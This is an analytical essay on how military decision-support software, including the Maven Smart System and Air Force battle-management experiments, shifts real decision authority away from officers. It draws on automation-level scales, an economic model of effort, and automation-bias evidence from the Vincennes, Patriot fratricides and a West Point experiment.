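# Who Decides When Machines Assist: Soldiers, Computers and the Military Chain of Command

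## How does a computer come to make a decision that a soldier signs?

Most military software that helps with targeting is a decision support system, which gathers data and gives a person assessments, warnings, rankings or options. That person keeps formal authority, the recognised right to make the decision. But real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, can still shift to the software, usually in small steps that each look like clerical help.

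Nobody can watch every drone feed and satellite image, so software selects what to show an officer who approves strikes from a headquarters. It labels one shape a truck and another a rocket launcher, ranks these objects, and cuts the ranking to a short list. It then pairs the top entry with a weapon and an aircraft. Accepting that entry takes one click and choosing anything else takes more work, so the top entry becomes the default. The number of entries waiting behind it determines how fast the officer works. The officer is left to say yes or no to each target nomination, a proposal to attack something or someone.

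This filtering matters only when an officer who saw all the raw data would have chosen a different target. The officer can reject a bad nomination but cannot select a vehicle that the software dropped two steps earlier, because the officer never learns that the vehicle was there.

### Four stages and ten levels

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently doing something that a human formerly did. Under that definition, a computer sorting images counts as automation just as much as one firing a missile.

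Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. A machine can do little or nearly everything at each stage, and the amount can differ between stages. They warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". To describe how much the machine does, they used a ten-step scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. In plain words, the scale is as follows.

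| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses among the few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Takes it or looks elsewhere |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion on approval | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Acts unless someone objects within a set time | Can veto |
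| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | May never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

The phrase "human in the loop", which means that a person must approve each action, fits everything up to level 5. At level 6 the person is "on the loop" and can only veto. Public argument about military AI tends to focus on that boundary. But the scale applies to each of the four stages separately. If a targeting system discards thousands of images without telling anyone, it can be close to level 10 for gathering and analysis but at level 5 for the decision to strike, so the officer is in the loop only for that decision.

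Critics of the scale object, with some justification, that it assumes people must give up control as automation increases. Software can do a great deal of work and still leave an officer in charge if it lets the officer change the filter, look at what was rejected and reorder the list. Whether the officer stays in charge of a given system depends on its design and on how much time the officer has.

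### Maven Smart System

The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began in 2017 to bring AI to military users. The data company Palantir is its chief software contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system's functions in enough detail to follow a target through all four stages.

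In the gathering stage, Maven pulls many feeds onto one map. The version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. In the analysis stage, computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and people can confirm or correct the label. In the decision stage, a user picks a detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user compares them on time to strike, distance and fuel, then orders the strike on the same screen and watches the result through the same feeds.

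According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), once a human approves, the artillery version automatically sends target data and fire orders to the guns. This almost exactly matches level 5.

Maven also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Analysts can put questions to it in ordinary English, and the models can look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. CSIS cites an anonymous intelligence official's estimate that language models speed up targeting fivefold, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS also says that Maven speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgement, but the evidence it cites for Maven's gains concerns speed, output and staff numbers, so the claim about judgement is largely assertion.

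Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. A Pentagon official said the number had passed 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By early 2026, every combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run US operations, held licences. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

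The most repeated claim about Maven, that it let 20 people do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In those exercises, Probasco reported, a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise in person.

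The figure is therefore an informed estimate. The newer cell fired at practice targets, while the older one fought a war two decades earlier with the communications of the time, and Probasco did not publish the measure on which the two matched. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco later made a stronger claim, that 20 people accomplished work that had required 2,000. It is believable that the newer cell needed far fewer people, even if the ratio is not exact, because many of the staff in older headquarters spent their time moving data between systems by hand. But some of those people also looked at the data as they moved it, and a cell of 20 has fewer people who might notice a problem. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm perform worse, and the developers then improved it.

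### Illustration 1: minutes per nomination

Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make one thousand high-quality decisions an hour, counting both the targets that firing units choose and those they dismiss. The following example uses invented numbers to show what that pace means for the people who approve the decisions.

Suppose 20 reviewers each work 10 hours a day, or 12,000 minutes in total. If 1,000 nominations arrive each day and one reviewer handles each, a nomination gets 12 minutes, which is enough to open the imagery, check the date of the underlying intelligence and ask a colleague. At 10,000 nominations a day, each gets 72 seconds, and keeping the 12 minutes would take 200 reviewers. If two of the 20 reviewers must see every nomination at that volume, each has 36 seconds to review it.

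Ten thousand nominations in a ten-hour day is a thousand an hour, so the Army's goal would leave each member of a 20-person cell with the same 72 seconds per nomination. Reviewers still have the right to refuse, but they have lost the time to find a reason to. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry from a hearing in Washington that September.

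If software filters out most of the candidates, reviewers can spend longer on the rest. How much this helps depends on how many of the remaining candidates are real.

### Illustration 2: how many flags are right

Suppose a classifier, which is software that sorts objects into classes, examines 10,000 candidate objects, of which 100, or 1 percent, are valid targets. It has 90 percent sensitivity, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 valid targets, and 95 percent specificity, meaning it correctly passes over 95 of every 100 other objects. Both rates are again invented, and they seem good.

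| | Valid targets | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 585 objects and is right about 90 of them, or 15 percent. Most of the flags are wrong because non-targets outnumber targets by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. If 10 percent of the objects were targets, the same classifier would be right about two flags in three. An accuracy figure therefore means little to an officer who does not know how common targets are in the search area.

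With the filter, the 20 reviewers from the first illustration could spend about 20 minutes on each flag, instead of the 72 seconds they had for each object in the unfiltered list of 10,000. They would need that time, because even if they caught nine of every ten false flags and made no mistakes with the real ones, they would still approve about 50 wrong targets along with 90 right ones. No one would examine the 9,415 objects in the second row, ten of which are valid targets.

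### From ranked targets to ready-made plans

In Maven as CSIS describes it, a person still starts the process by opening the map and choosing a detection. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of War announced Agent Network, a project that automates part of this work too. It uses software agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the combatant commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, according to MyChesCo's *Pentagon Expands AI Targeting Tools Under New Acceleration Push*.

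The department says Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. On the ten-step scale, that rules out level 6 and above for the strike. Everything before the strike could still be at level 3 or 4, where the software selects which developments to bring to a commander's attention and which few responses to suggest. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concern about the power and governance of such agents.

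The US Air Force has produced some of the most direct public evidence on how good machine-made options are, through a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each sprint brings together software developers and air battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft in combat, for two weeks in Las Vegas. The first took place in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions*.

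The second, in July 2025, dealt with matching a weapon to a target that someone has already identified. Six companies and one Air Force team watched crews work without help, then wrote software to assist them. The final runs compared crews with and without the software on speed, quantity and quality, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that the software gave the battle managers a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons for the ranking.

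Officials gave different accounts of the results. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster than people and produced thirty times as many. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the algorithm took about eight seconds and the operators took 16 minutes, a factor of 120. He said the algorithm produced ten plans and the operators produced three. The two officials may have been describing different runs. Ohlund said the machines' error rates were comparable to human ones, and that a single fix would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to over 90. Claude said that not all the plans were workable, and gave the example of using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

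The number of options the software generates may matter more than its speed. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, which is more than any battle manager would read. The software ranked the solutions according to the commander's intent, so in practice the crew could choose only from those near the top.

The third sprint, in autumn 2025, moved on to whole courses of action for an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base, and protecting a drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, according to Henley's Air Force account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. Evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human plans.

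Ohlund himself gave reasons for caution about this seemingly one-sided result in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their training and put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no background in electronic warfare. Humans and machines alike received about 20 pages of briefing documents beforehand, but only the humans forgot parts of them. The company behind the 97 percent had reworked the spreadsheets and text so that its tool could process them. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing an executable plan, and none of the tools was ready for operational use.

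So the experiment is weak evidence that software plans better than an experienced staff on familiar tasks. It is better evidence about unfamiliar tasks, which may matter more for the question of who decides. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in the second sprint, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. He also said that such a tool is valuable for the options he would not have thought of. Together, his remarks imply that the software helps him most with satellites, ships and cyber operations, where he is least able to tell a good suggestion from a bad one.

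In May 2026 the Air Force linked three functions into one workflow, in which software categorised incoming objects, matched capabilities to them and generated courses of action. Captain Adam Sochia said his team completed five or six taskings in 50 minutes to an hour, the time one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*. An error in categorising an object can now affect the other two steps before a person sees the result. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* describes the design and aims of a later sprint with a mixed Air Force and Space Force crew, but gives no times or error rates.

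### When should the machine have the decision?

If a machine's options are usually good, the person who signs has less reason to check them carefully. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) built an economic model of this in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapting a 1997 model of authority by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

An organisation must give the final say over a choice of projects to a human employee or to an AI. One project suits the organisation best and gives it a benefit of B. Another suits the employee best, giving the employee b and the organisation only αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is close to 1, the organisation and the employee want nearly the same thing. If the organisation's favourite project goes ahead, the employee receives a share β of b. The other projects are bad enough that doing nothing, which yields zero, is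 better than choosing without information.

At the start, nobody knows which project is which. The employee finds out with probability e, and a higher e costs more effort. The AI finds out with probability E, at no cost. Whichever of the two lacks the final say reports its findings, and the other then chooses. The organisation can expect:

- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the human has the final say;
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI has it.

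The employee keeps adding effort until the burden of a little more exceeds the gain. That gain is (1 − βE)b for an employee with the final say and (1 − E)b for one without it. Because β is at most 1, the second is never larger, so people who hold the decision try at least as hard as people who do not. Both gains shrink as E grows, so people are less careful under either arrangement when the machine is better. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

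A worked case shows the size of the effect. It uses the paper's example cost function, e²/2 for effort e, with B and b set to 1, α to 0.9 and β to 0.5. Without any AI, the employee always finds the answer and the organisation gets 0.90. With an AI that finds the answer half the time, the organisation is worse off whoever has the final say. If the human has it, effort falls to 0.75 and the organisation gets 0.80. If the AI has it, effort falls to 0.5 and the organisation gets about 0.73. With these numbers, the AI has to find the answer about nine times in ten before the organisation benefits from having it. The example favours the human by assuming that one working alone never fails, but the mechanism does not depend on that assumption.

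The model yields four kinds of AI. A very reliable one should replace the human as decision-maker. A weaker one should augment a human who still makes the decision, provided that human keeps making an effort. If human effort drops sharply as the AI improves, the organisation may do best with an AI that is less reliable than it could be, or with an "antagonistic" one whose recommendations the human dislikes enough to work to avoid. Susan Athey told Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, that an organisation might leave humans in charge even where the AI decides better, "because that motivates them to pay attention".

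The model's assumptions limit how far this applies to a military headquarters. In the basic version, the AI either finds the right answer or stays silent, whereas the classifier in the second illustration raised 495 false flags. An extension allows for a biased AI that sometimes recommends a worse project. The model also assumes that everyone knows how reliable the machine is, which soldiers in a new theatre of war seldom do. It includes no time pressure and no enemy trying to deceive the sensors. The employee works for private gain, while an officer approving strikes has other reasons to be careful, including the lives at stake. The paper is theoretical and has no data on how people behave. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, provide more direct evidence of that.

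One result of the model holds despite most of these objections. An officer with the full right to refuse still has less reason to check a list closely when the machine that produced it is usually right. Promising a human decision establishes who has formal authority, but in the model it does not determine how much effort that person puts into the decision.

### Human staffs filtered too

Defenders of these systems reply that generals have never looked at raw reports, and that staff officers have always chosen what to show them, in what order and with which recommendation on top, before the general signed. Ohlund made the same comparison in DefenseScoop. He said an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but, like any good staff officer, prepares the information and packages the options for the general. He wants computers to do that work and present "the highest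 quality menu of decisions".

The planning of air strikes supports his point. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour cycle that starts with guidance from above and ends with aircraft taking off. For about 24 of those hours, staffs develop targets, nominate them and merge them into a single prioritised list. Recently they have done most of this in spreadsheets and slides, but different headquarters hold different versions and struggle to keep them up to date. The mismatches can endanger civilians and friendly troops. Large staffs and careful procedures also did not prevent the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or of the Kunduz hospital in Afghanistan in 2015. Software that holds one current list would remove a source of error, and it could keep a record of everything it discarded, which few human staffs do.

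The reply is right about filtering itself. Part of the real authority lay with the staff long before any of it lay with software, and a commander who signs a list without questions has given that authority away in either case. But when a staff takes a day over a list, many people have a chance to object, including people whose only task is to copy a grid reference from one system to another. A tool that takes eight seconds removes both the delay and those chances. Errors can also spread further, because a badly set threshold in software with 100,000 users could affect all of them on the same day, whereas one headquarters' bad habit used to stay in that headquarters.

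The other difference is who can be held answerable. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, is an enthusiast who wants the military to treat software agents as subordinates with a mission and a commander, but grants that the analogy fails on answerability. A person ordered into a position becomes answerable for it and a software agent does not, so Nichols concludes that the commander must own every authority and every risk. With a human staff, a commander can ask the officer who left a building off the list why it happened, and relieve that officer if the answer is bad. Officers who know this have a reason to take care over the list.

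## How far do soldiers defer to a machine's recommendation?

Soldiers can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias leads people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. Under-reliance, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion, leads them to reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

Most of what outsiders know about real crews comes from accident inquiries. These record behaviour under fire in great detail, but none is held when a crew rightly overrules or trusts a machine. Experiments cover both successes and failures, but their subjects are usually civilians with nothing at stake.

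### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that joins a long-range radar to computers and displays. Aegis kept a recording, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators could compare what the consoles had shown, second by second, with what the crew believed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988) contains these differences:

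| | Recorded data | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Falling, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Transponder reply | Mode III, which any aircraft can send | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Veering off towards an attack position |

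The crew had seven minutes between detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire, and they were fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and when the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, loose gear fell in the control room. Bandar Abbas was both a military and a civilian airfield. Iran had recently moved F-14s there, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July.

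The misidentification began with a transponder reading. An identification friend or foe (IFF) system sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. The sailor in charge of identification selected the airliner on his console as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the airliner, but the console kept accepting replies from around the airfield because an operator had to move the reception area by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, and the military code that appeared on the console probably came from an aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The code appeared once, briefly, but the sailor had already announced an F-14.

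Aegis equipment therefore contributed to the first error, since the console showed one aircraft as selected while receiving signals from a different place. The altitude error has no such technical explanation. The tactical information coordinator, who monitored nearby aircraft, repeatedly reported over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end, although his own console showed a steady climb. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. Fogarty also thought it possible that the coordinator had simply confused range with altitude. Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. One supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet before the missile struck, but the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the strike, as it fell.

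The officer advising the captain on air threats could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He passed the report on without looking, and later explained that he "reacted to people" he had worked with and thought reliable. The captain, who habitually relied on his operators rather than a console of his own, was concentrating on the gunboats. The task force commander, on another ship, heard that an F-14 was closing in and agreed to an engagement if the Vincennes warned the aircraft first. At each step up the chain of command, a senior officer relied on a report from someone more junior, and nobody checked it against the screen.

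About 18 miles to the east, the captain of the frigate USS Sides judged the same aircraft to be no threat. He based this on its course, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The judgment was easier for him because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He thought the captain would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat anyway, because it was unidentified, had come from a military airfield, and was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. The three officers'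 judgements about blame deserve some suspicion, because they all belonged to the armed forces that had fired the missiles, and Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran. The finding about the altitude is much firmer, because it comes from the recording and counts against the crew.

Crowe also pointed out that Aegis had never been able to identify an aircraft's type. The captain and his senior staff watched large screens that could not show altitude in real time, so they had to turn to a smaller display to read it. Crowe recommended that the large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

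The crew gave too much weight to one machine reading, the stray transponder code, and ignored another, the altitude. Both errors fit their expectation of an F-14. If they had trusted Aegis more, they would have had the right altitude, but trusting the identification console more would have made the original mistake worse.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system accepted its classification of two friendly aircraft as enemy missiles.

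*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes Patriot's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, which corresponds to level 5 on the ten-step scale. In automatic mode, which corresponds to level 6, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, learned from one of its engineers that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the US deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are harder to tell apart.

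When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army was nevertheless very pleased with Patriot after the war, and reduced the training and experience level of its crews.

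#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the British board of inquiry.

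Patriot's computer recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered the many types found around the world, but the board thought they should have matched the known threat from Iraq. A descending Tornado met the criteria. The Patriot crew queried the aircraft and received no answer. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using.

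The lack of a reply was one of the criteria behind the machine's classification, so it gave the crew no separate reason to believe that classification, though it may have seemed like confirmation. Other units might have provided better evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

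The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the board found that they had followed those rules. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and the training had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. The crew had engagement authority for this shot, meaning the right to order the use of a weapon against a target, but the people who had chosen the system's classification criteria and designed the training held much of the real authority.

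#### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made the launchers ready.

On 2 April radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. Because the batteries under the director's command were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile, guided by its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

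Central Command's official summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from this account. It says that one Patriot battery mistook the jet for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. The reports made all three groups increasingly confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. This may be the same order that Hawley describes as an order to get ready, but the public accounts do not establish whether it is.

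If Hawley is right, nobody decided to fire. The director provided a second check in principle, but his order removed the only barrier to an automatic launch. If the summary is right, people did decide to fire, but they relied on agreement between two batteries. That agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because both batteries used the same kind of system and could easily share an error.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair and a product of hindsight, since the launch crew probably did not know they were shooting at a friendly aircraft.

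Officers do not always order a halt, even after an explicit warning. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

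#### Why the crews trusted Patriot

Patriot had earned some of the trust its crews placed in it. In Iraq it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted eight certain successes and one probable one. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Patriot shot down two of those aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. As with the invented classifier described earlier, this small error rate was dangerous because real targets were rare. Two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were attacks on friendly aircraft.

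The panel concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol would work well in a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also criticised the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and the weak links between air defence units.

Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and the Army acknowledged in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied". The general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

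In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traced the problem to well before that minute. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the results did not reach crew training or procedures. The Army's own boards criticised "rote drills" and a "blind faith in technology". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key command positions. Hawley warned against blaming the operators too much, because they had largely done what the Army taught them to do.

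Hawley had argued against relying on automatic mode since 1992, so he had a personal interest in showing that the warning was correct. But the British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training crews to trust the system.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military system do not always apply to another. Patriot can fire by itself, while an officer working through a ranked list in Maven usually has more than a minute and can look at the imagery. The Patriot cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such an officer would accept a bad recommendation, but they do show that fully trained soldiers can over-trust a machine when their training encourages it.

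### An experiment with West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested how people with military training respond to advice from an algorithm. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university.

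The civilians came from a study Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. It found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI, in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. This would suggest that a short introduction to AI could make someone more likely to over-trust it, and deeper experience would help.

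Both groups had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. The last five rounds were harder because some pictures completely hid one of the three features.

After most answers, participants received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could then change their answers. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

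| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after receiving advice | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures understate how often people followed bad advice, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The last row comes from a statistical model that uses only easier rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. In that model, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as civilians. The cadet estimate is fairly imprecise, but its 95 percent confidence interval (4.4 to 12.1 percent) does not overlap with the civilian interval (15.0 to 21.3 percent).

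Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may have helped the cadets do better, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical model neither a stronger AI background nor a better practice score predicted less automation bias. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier, mostly before chatbots became widely known. Participation was voluntary, and fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey.

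The civilians' practice score of 52 percent was barely better than guessing, since each picture had two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, so the civilians may have accepted wrong answers as much because they found the task difficult as because of their attitude to machines.

#### Trust in machines and trust in people

Cadets and civilians both changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. In each group the difference was less than a tenth and was not statistically significant. The participants may therefore have shown a general willingness to take advice. The adviser aboard the Vincennes showed the same willingness when he passed on a colleague's report without checking his console.

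Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Trusting a tested system more is sensible in principle, but the experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so the description gave no indication of the advice's accuracy. The cadets were trusting whoever had vouched for the adviser. The Army had also told Patriot crews that their system was reliable, although its own tests had shown otherwise.

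The participants in the experiment could also ignore the analyst's advice without disobeying an order, and nobody senior to them recommended an answer. A lieutenant faces a harder choice when a general's staff has already endorsed a machine's target nomination, because rejecting it also means disagreeing with a superior. The experiment did not test this situation, which is common in a military headquarters.

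### What civilian samples can show

Civilian samples are useful for studying ordinary human judgement. Thousands of people can take the same online test, so researchers can detect small effects and compare countries. In the full sample of 9,000, for instance, people were significantly more likely to switch when an adviser was described as well tested, though this effect did not appear among the 702 young civilians. Researchers can also use random assignment to change one feature of the advice at a time, which is impossible in an accident inquiry.

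These samples are much less useful for predicting how often a trained crew will make a mistake. A survey participant deals with an unfamiliar adviser for a few minutes, while a Patriot operator may work with one system for years and see it succeed almost every time. That experience could make the operator either better at recognising the system's faults or more complacent. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, supports the idea that it breeds complacency. People made more automation errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This fits the economic prediction by Athey, Bryan and Gans that people put in less effort as the machine improves.

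CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that the design of an interface can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots. It also compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis.

The West Point study brings the evidence closer to the armed forces, but its cadets were students who had not yet commanded a unit. They took a 12-minute survey for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with sergeants, more senior officers and members of other services. They also warn that an organisation can itself create over-reliance if senior leaders instruct personnel, in written procedures, to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

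Surveys of opinion are an even weaker guide to behaviour, because a cautious answer on a questionnaire does not establish what the same person would do with a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to decide. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied American cadets' attitudes to AI in war, and Lushenko later ran an experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that participants trust AI in theory but hold conservative views about how to use and oversee it. The cadets in their own study were similar. They were more likely than civilians to see benefits in AI, but more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than people.

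The experiment also tested only one kind of automation bias, the tendency to follow a bad recommendation. It did not test whether participants would miss something the machine failed to flag. That kind of error may matter more with systems such as Maven, where software filters information before an officer sees it.

### Rejecting good advice

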